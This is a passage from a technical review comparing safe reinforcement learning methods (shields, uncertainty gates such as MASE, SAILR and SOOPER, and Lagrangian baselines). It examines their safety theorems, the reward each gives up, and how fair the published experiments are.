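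Without a model, ProSh can't compute the best way to divide the budget among the possible next states, so it gives each state its own lowest expected cost plus the same leftover amount. The slippery slope that exposed the gap in SOOPER's theorem is an example. The robot has a budget of 20 and an even chance of sliding into a pit that costs 36 to leave, so stepping onto the slope has an expected cost of 18 and leaves 2 units over. ProSh gives the robot 38 units if it slides into the pit and 2 if it keeps its footing, which averages 20 and so avoids SOOPER's mistake. A shield with a model could give it 36 and 4, which has the same average but leaves more budget where the robot can use it. ProSh's optimality theorem covers only environments without randomness, where the budget doesn't have to be divided.

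The safety theorem allows for errors in the critic. If no estimate is wrong by more than $\Delta$, the expected cost exceeds the initial budget by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta=0.1$, this is 20 units, which exceeds the budgets of 5 and 10 used in the experiments. Keeping the excess below 1 would require every estimate to be within 0.005 of the true value. A critic at the start of training is far less accurate than that, so the theorem offers no useful protection then. As future work, the paper proposes a safety margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy.

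In practice, ProSh did better than its theorem guarantees. The tests covered six simulated tasks, with three training runs each. ProSh stayed within budget throughout on the two tasks with running robots, and after a few steps on the two circle-driving tasks. On the two goal tasks, its average cost was within budget, but the spread between runs extended above it. The Lagrangian versions of TD3 went far over budget there. CPO also exceeded the budget on these tasks, but earned more reward than ProSh.

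### Shields for changing conditions, with and without a multiplier

A robot's dynamics can change from one episode to the next, for example when it carries a heavier load or drives on a wet floor. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, built a shield that adjusts to such changes without retraining. Before the agent started learning, they trained a set of neural networks on recorded movements. A weighted sum of the networks' outputs predicts the robot's next state, and the agent continually refits the weights to its latest movements.

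The shield does nothing while the robot is well away from any hazard. When the robot gets closer, the shield samples several actions from the learner's policy and gives each a score:

$$\text{score}=\text{predicted safety margin}-2L\,\Gamma.$$

The safety margin might be the distance to the nearest hazard. $L$ limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and $\Gamma$ is an uncertainty bound that adaptive conformal prediction widens after large prediction errors. With $L=1$ and a predicted distance of 0.30, an action passes if $\Gamma$ is 0.10 and fails if it is 0.20. The robot takes one of the best-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring action anyway.

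The theorem limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the probability that a prediction misses by more than $\Gamma$, and $\bar\epsilon$ covers the failures that remain when the prediction is good enough, such as those in states with no safe action. Kwon and colleagues used $\delta=0.02$. Even with $\bar\epsilon=0$, this permits 20 unsafe steps in an average episode of 1,000 steps. The theorem gives no value for $\bar\epsilon$ beyond placing it between 0 and 1, and at 1 the bound is empty. Since it concerns a long-run average, it also doesn't protect the first episodes.

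The recorded movements came from 1,000 episodes (a million steps) of a trained PPO policy. PPO has no safety constraint, so for a real robot this data would have to come from a simulator or closely supervised driving.

Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with RCPO, a Lagrangian method, and added a term to the learner's objective that discourages actions with high predicted long-term costs. They tested this on eight tasks with the Point and Car robots, varying gravity, friction, damping, mass and inertia between episodes. The combination had lower costs than the Lagrangian methods alone and earned competitive rewards, even though only the other methods received the true values of the hidden quantities. The advantage held in conditions outside the training range, and results were similar with PPO-Lagrangian as the base. The training comparison covers only the last 20 rounds of each run.

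The shield and the multiplier each make up for a weakness in the other. The shield usually checks only one or two steps ahead, so it can stop a robot from driving into a hazard but not from entering a corner where every way out is dangerous. The multiplier penalizes the costs that get past the shield, so the learner learns to avoid such corners. But the multiplier rises only if some costs get past. With a perfect shield, a multiplier that started at zero would stay there, and the learner would keep relying on the shield.

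The shield checked actions in 7–29% of steps, depending on the task, and the complete method made episodes take 5–45% longer to run.

### How a shield differs from an uncertainty gate

Wachi and colleagues describe MASE as a variant of the shields that filter actions before the learner chooses. This is accurate as far as the learner's choices are concerned, because both methods give an unconstrained learner a set of permitted actions and both have safety proofs that hold for any learner. They differ in what they need to know and in what happens when no permitted actions remain.

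| | Classical shield | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Known before training | the safety rule, and every state an action might lead to | how the costs of similar actions are related, and enough about costs to permit one action at the start |
| Learned during training | nothing | the cost of each action |
| No permitted action left | impossible if the model is right | emergency stop |
| Penalty for the learner | none needed | a penalty that grows as uncertainty shrinks |
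| Guarantee | no violations, if the model covers everything that can happen | no violations in the whole of training with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the bound is valid and the stop always works |

MASE has no map of the rover's surroundings, so it needs the penalty to keep the learner from going back to a ledge with no safe way off. A shield with a map would block the path to that ledge, because reaching it means losing the game. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that their shield doesn't have to alter the reward.

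In return, MASE can correct its mistakes. If a shield's model overstates a danger, the shield permanently blocks good actions that MASE could permit once it had enough data. If the model omits a danger, the shield allows the same accident repeatedly, whereas MASE would at least add the measured cost to its data after the first accident.

The probabilities in the guarantees also mean different things. A risk-allowance shield with $p=0.05$ allows a 5% chance of failure in every episode, even when its model is perfect. For MASE, $\delta=0.05$ is the chance that its statistical bound is wrong at some point during training. Over 1,000 episodes, the shield allows about 50 failures on average, while MASE has a 95% chance of having none.

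Learned shields fall between the two. The adaptive shield of Kwon and colleagues subtracts an uncertainty margin from a prediction and blocks any action that fails the resulting test, which effectively makes it an uncertainty gate. But it has no emergency stop or reliable backup, so when every sampled action fails, the robot still takes one of them.

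## How much reward does each approach give up?

Gates and shields give up any reward that the blocked actions would have brought, but in published experiments they did not always earn less than Lagrangian methods, which let the learner try every action. MASE finished training on Safety Gym with less reward than the Lagrangian method it was compared with, while SAILR, SOOPER and two shields earned about as much as constrained learners or more. The tasks, constraints and agents' starting knowledge differ so much that the size of the loss in one experiment is a poor guide to another.

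### Where the reward goes

Take the two robots that cross a room with a dangerous patch of floor, both at an average cost of 20. Suppose Robot A earns 30 per episode and Robot B earns 25. If a budget of 25 applies to the average cost, Robot A's policy is the better choice. If the budget applies to every episode, Robot A has to stop in the one episode out of ten in which it gets stuck. If it has earned 15 by then, its average falls to

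$$0.9\times30+0.1\times15=28.5.$$

The stricter constraint therefore reduces reward by 1.5, because some episodes end early. A large penalty for stopping would increase this loss. If the penalty exceeds 35, the learner chooses Robot B's policy, which never triggers a stop but earns only 25.

A gate may also forbid places that are in fact safe, because it lacks data about them or because its backup can't cope there. And a cautious agent may simply take longer to learn. To separate these losses, let $J_{\text{avg}}$ be the best return with the average cost within budget, $J_{\text{all}}$ the best return when every episode must stay within budget, $J_{\text{gate}}$ the best return the gate permits, and $J_{\text{end}}$ what the agent earns after training. Then

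$$J_{\text{avg}}-J_{\text{end}}=(J_{\text{avg}}-J_{\text{all}})+(J_{\text{all}}-J_{\text{gate}})+(J_{\text{gate}}-J_{\text{end}}).$$

Any method that meets the stricter constraint has to give up $J_{\text{avg}}-J_{\text{all}}$ in reward. The gate causes a further loss of $J_{\text{all}}-J_{\text{gate}}$, and more training can reduce the remaining loss, $J_{\text{gate}}-J_{\text{end}}$. Most experiments measure only the total, $J_{\text{avg}}-J_{\text{end}}$.

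### MASE on Safety Gym

Wachi and colleagues trained MASE on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 with five random seeds, a cost budget of 20 per episode and obstacles in fixed positions. They compared it with plain TRPO, which ignores cost; TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which limit the average cost; and Sauté RL, which penalises going over the budget but has no gate to prevent it.

MASE stayed within budget in every episode. TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO found rewarding policies but went over budget during training and were still over at the end. Sauté RL was much safer than those three, but exceeded the budget in some episodes, and its reward fell markedly during training. MASE found better policies than Sauté RL from less data. But in a longer run on CarGoal1, MASE finished with less reward than the baselines.

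Wachi and colleagues plot these rewards but don't tabulate them. They describe the final policy as near-optimal but give no value for the best return under this constraint, so the gap is hard to judge. They do tabulate the emergency stops, which account for some of the shortfall.

| Task | Stops in the first 400 episodes | Stops in the last 100 | Total in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 130 (33%) | 24 (24%) | 154 (31%) |
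| CarGoal1 | 351 (88%) | 46 (46%) | 397 (79%) |

Stops in the last 100 episodes reduce the agent's reward by about 12% in PointGoal1 and 23% in CarGoal1, assuming reward comes in evenly and a stopped episode ends halfway through on average. The table's count is a little puzzling because the settings list 500 rounds of 10,000 steps, enough for 5,000 episodes of the usual length. The table may cover only one episode per round.

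Each stop comes after at least 20 unsafe steps, so the 397 stops in CarGoal1 mean at least 7,940 unsafe steps, all within the constraint.

Wachi and colleagues attribute MASE's lower reward to stops that limit exploration and to an uncertainty estimate that is sometimes too conservative. Their comparison with early termination suggests that the estimate matters little here, since the early-terminated agent has no such estimate and its average reward and cost followed much the same curves. Most of the loss probably comes from the budget, because the agent has to abandon episodes that have used it up and can't rely on routes whose cost is low on average but occasionally very high.

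MASE's advantage over Sauté RL may have a similar explanation. A Sauté RL agent that exceeds its safety budget keeps collecting penalties for the rest of the episode, whereas an agent that MASE stops can start a new episode immediately.

The penalty for stopping in these experiments was −1, far smaller than the optimality theorem requires. This may help explain why the Car robot still had to be stopped in almost half of its last 100 episodes. With the same penalty, Robot A in the example above would keep taking its risky route despite occasional stops.

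The results are quite different in the grid worlds, where the limit applies to every step. MASE earned the same reward as SNO-MDP when the limit was fixed. SNO-MDP can't handle a changing limit and broke it in 87 episodes, while MASE earned 2.4 times as much reward, with a spread of 1.0. The fixed-limit result is more useful because it shows that the more general gate gave up no reward compared with an algorithm built for that case.

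### Gates that start with a backup policy

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point robot that earns reward for driving fast round a circle of radius 5. The robot must stay within a strip that extends 2.5 to either side of the circle's centre, so two thirds of the circle is out of bounds. The robot earns 10 per step on the circle at its top speed of 2. To complete a lap safely, it has to cut across the circle inside the strip, and halfway across it earns at most 1.4 per step. Every safe policy gives up this reward, with or without a gate.

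The baselines for SAILR were CPO, a primal-dual method (a Lagrangian method, here with PPO as the learner), and a variant of the primal-dual method with a learned filter for risky actions. SAILR used braking as its backup and estimated risk with a neural network, a correct model of the robot, or a model with half the robot's true mass. Over ten seeds, all three versions had higher final returns, safer final policies and fewer violations during training than the baselines.

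The second task used half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed and must keep one part of its body within a range of heights. Over eight seeds, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the other methods, and its final return, measured without the gate, was comparable to CPO's. However, the version with a crude rule for interruptions was unsafe when it ran without the gate.

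The gate had considerable advantages in data and computation. Its neural network learned from 10 million state-action pairs, spread evenly over the point robot's full range of states and actions. On half-cheetah, the better version planned 16 steps ahead with a model of the robot, and each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server. The estimates also used a smoothed cost, which on the point task began to rise half a unit before the edge of the strip, so the gate had some signal before the robot reached it.

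When Wagener and colleagues repeated the point task with the original cost, which is zero until the robot leaves the strip, only the version of SAILR with a correct model still combined safe training with a high return. The other methods again broke the constraint many times but ended with high returns, so part of SAILR's lead in final return may depend on the smoothed cost. With the original cost and a gate based on the wrong mass, SAILR had a growing number of violations, its training became unstable and its return fell.

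On half-cheetah, a larger penalty for interruptions lowered the final return and made the final policy safer, in line with SAILR's bound on lost reward. With a larger penalty, the agent also learned to be safe sooner.

### The same starting policy for everyone

In the SAILR experiments, only the gate could use a backup policy. When Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method, they removed this advantage by starting every method from the same cautious policy. All the methods also used the same model-based architecture. CRPO improves reward while the agent is within budget and reduces cost while it is not.

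On five simulated tasks, the cautious policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length or motor strength. SOOPER kept its average cost within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned about as much reward as the best of the other methods that stayed within budget, or more. A method that went over budget could still earn more.

SOOPER also earned more reward than the other methods on PointGoal1 when all of them started from a policy trained on 2 million recorded steps. It achieved near-optimal reward without violating the constraint on a task where the agent must swing up a pole using only camera images.

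The most realistic test used a remote-controlled racing car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The starting policy came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as that policy, and its cost stayed within budget throughout, over five seeds. In a second version, the starting policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER also improved on it safely. Both tests are good evidence that the gate allows a policy to improve on real hardware. However, they compare SOOPER only with its starting policy, which was deliberately cautious, so a doubled reward can still be well below the highest reward a safe policy could earn.

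Some smaller experiments help separate the sources of lost reward. In one, Wendl and colleagues halved the goal's radius in PointGoal1, making the goal harder to find. They gave SOOPER a backup that already knew how to reach the larger goal, and gave SAILR a backup that only braked. Both learners started from the same trained policy and both agents met the constraint, but the agent with the braking backup learned more slowly. Two other agents, whose learners started from scratch, had not mastered the task after 200 episodes, although one had the better backup. Much of the reward that a gate seems to save or lose may therefore depend on what the learner knew at the start.

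A more cautious backup doesn't necessarily lower the final reward. On PointGoal2, three backups with different degrees of caution gave the agent different initial rewards, but SOOPER reached optimal performance from all three. Worse cases are possible in theory, such as a narrow bridge that the backup can't handle, but these tasks apparently contained no such obstacle.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues kept SOOPER's gate but replaced its unconstrained learner with CRPO, a constrained algorithm that learns from costs as well as rewards. The gate protects both agents in the same way. In these tasks, CRPO was consistently slower and earned less reward. Because the experiment tested only one constrained algorithm, it doesn't settle whether leaving the learner unconstrained is better in general.

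The method's success depended on ending the simulated episode whenever the backup would take over. Without this signal, the learner got no feedback that it was relying on the backup, so it kept proposing unsafe actions and earned less reward than the best safe policy.

On the pole task, a heavier penalty for uncertainty made the agent meet its constraint more consistently and reduced its reward only slightly. Regret was lowest with a medium-sized exploration bonus, because the agent explored too little when the bonus was too small and spent too many early episodes exploring when it was too large.

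### Shields and a multiplier that hardly moves

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared PPO with their risk-allowance shield against plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. In the four grid worlds with a maximum reward of 1, the shielded agent ended at or close to 1, so it gave up almost no final reward. On the data-streaming task, where safety and reward conflict, its reward improved but stayed below zero, the value for a stream without interruptions. The main drawback was that the shielded agent learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO on most tasks and much more slowly on the lava maps, although 100,000 steps were always enough.

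The shielded agent also earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on all the tasks, though both appeared to learn the constraint. Unlike the shield, these two methods had no model of the dangers. But they had a looser limit on the data-streaming task, listed as 0.01, ten times the shield's.

The result is weak evidence against Lagrangian methods in general, because PPO-Lagrangian started every run with a multiplier of 10, which gives the reward advantage a weight of only 1/11 in the combined advantage. With the plain update rule, each update lowers the multiplier by at most the step size times the cost limit, since the cost can't be negative.

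In the larger of the two grid worlds with bombs, the limit was 0.05 and training lasted 100,000 steps. With one update every 2,048 steps, there was time for 48 updates. At a step size of 0.05, the multiplier could have fallen by at most

$$48\times0.05\times0.05=0.12.$$

Even a step size ten times as large would have left the Lagrange multiplier at 8.8, so PPO-Lagrangian probably trained with a nearly constant penalty. If the penalty for each bomb is ten times the reward for the goal, the agent may learn to avoid both.

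Hamel-De le Court and colleagues saw that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian struggled with strict limits, so they repeated the comparison with three seeds and the limit raised to 0.5. CPO then found the best policy on two of the tasks, roughly within its limit but much more slowly than the shielded agent. On the other tasks, neither method converged within a million steps. PPO-Lagrangian also failed on the two easier tasks, which they attributed to its slow multiplier. The multiplier again started at 10, and with 20,000 steps per update, it was updated only 50 times in a million steps. At a step size of 0.05, it could not have fallen below 8.75. Starting it at zero would have been a fairer test.

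### A shield for longer manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, gave the Lagrangian method a better chance. Their agent moves through a simulated town by choosing options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The designer supplies rules for the probability that a single step is safe. From these, a critic learns the probability that the whole option is safe:

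$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $o$ is the option and $T$ the number of steps it takes. Ten steps that are each 99% safe make an option that is about 90% safe.

The shield multiplies the learner's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This makes dangerous options less likely but sets no upper limit on their probability. Suppose the learner would take a dangerous road with probability 0.9 and a safe one with probability 0.1. If the dangerous road's estimated safety is 0.1 and the safe road's is 1, the shielded agent still takes the dangerous road 47% of the time, because $0.09/(0.09+0.10)=0.47$.

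Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. On the large map, the safe route is a long detour. On the smaller map, the agent repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, so braking at the last moment may fail. The table shows how many fewer violations the shielded agent had than each of the other agents, over ten seeds.

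| Map | Rival | Critic trained beforehand | Critic trained along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options, no shield | violations near zero | 87% fewer |
| Large | Options, Lagrangian | violations near zero | 83% fewer |
| Small | Options, Lagrangian | 99% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Small | Options, penalty in the reward | 99% fewer | 79% fewer |
| Small | Shield that checks single steps | 98% fewer | 75% fewer |

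All the agents in the table learned to reach the goal with optimal or nearly optimal return, so the extra safety didn't reduce final reward. The last column is the fairer comparison, because training the critic beforehand requires experience that the other agents didn't have. Both versions still relied on correct safety rules and noise-free sensors, which the Lagrangian agent didn't need.

Some competing agents are missing from the table for the large map because they failed to solve it. The agents that chose single steps never learned to reach the goal, with or without a shield. The agent with a penalty in its reward had few violations but didn't solve the task either. Ascari and colleagues had tried several penalty sizes with five seeds each, so a careless choice of penalty probably doesn't explain this failure.

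### How comparable the results are

Each of these experiments gave the gate or shield something that at least one rival lacked, or held it to a different standard.

| Method | Its constraint | Constraint on the Lagrangian rival | Extra help for the gate or shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | cost at most 20 in every episode | average cost | an emergency stop that always works |
| SAILR | cap on the discounted probability of failure | the same | a backup policy, and a model or 10 million data points |
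| SOOPER | average cost within budget | the same | use of the shared starting policy as a backup during training |
| Risk-allowance shield | cap on the probability of failure | average cost, usually with the same number as the limit | an exact model of the dangers |
| Option shield | none, only a preference for safer options | average cost | correct safety rules for each step |

MASE faced the greatest mismatch. A Lagrangian method could aim for a similar standard by lowering its budget for average cost. If the average is 1, at most one episode in twenty can have a cost of 20 or more. But the agent would then have to avoid many high-reward shortcuts, so it too would probably earn less reward. Giving TRPO-Lagrangian an emergency stop after its twentieth unsafe step would also keep it within MASE's budget. Wachi and colleagues tested neither variant, so we can't tell from their results how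 much of MASE's lower reward is due to the gate.

The comparison between SOOPER and the primal-dual method used the same constraint, starting policy and architecture for both. It is the best evidence here that a gate need not reduce reward. But it covers only one gate with a good backup, and Wendl and colleagues did not test MASE.

Tuning is harder to judge. Wagener and colleagues adjusted the settings by hand until every algorithm performed well. Wachi and colleagues mostly took theirs from the Sauté RL paper, which is even-handed but may not suit every method. In all five papers, the researchers who proposed the new method also ran the methods it was compared with, using between three and ten seeds per experiment. Small differences in reward therefore deserve little weight, though an 80% drop in violations is harder to explain by luck or tuning.

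Final reward also measures only part of what an agent gives up. Suppose one method earns no reward for 100 episodes and then 50 per episode, while another earns none for 1,000 episodes and then 60 per episode. The second has the better final policy, but it doesn't catch up in total reward until episode 5,500. For a robot that does useful work while it learns, regret over the whole run may matter more than reward in the last 100 episodes. Wendl and colleagues plot regret, but only to compare exploration bonuses within SOOPER.

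None of the five papers compares an uncertainty gate, a Lagrangian method and a shield with a known model on the same task under the same constraint. The small grid worlds would suit this comparison because researchers can calculate the best safe return there and measure how far each method falls short of it. All three methods could start from the same policy and have the same cap on the risk of each episode. The violation count should include any violations that occur while collecting data for the gate's risk estimates or the shield's model.
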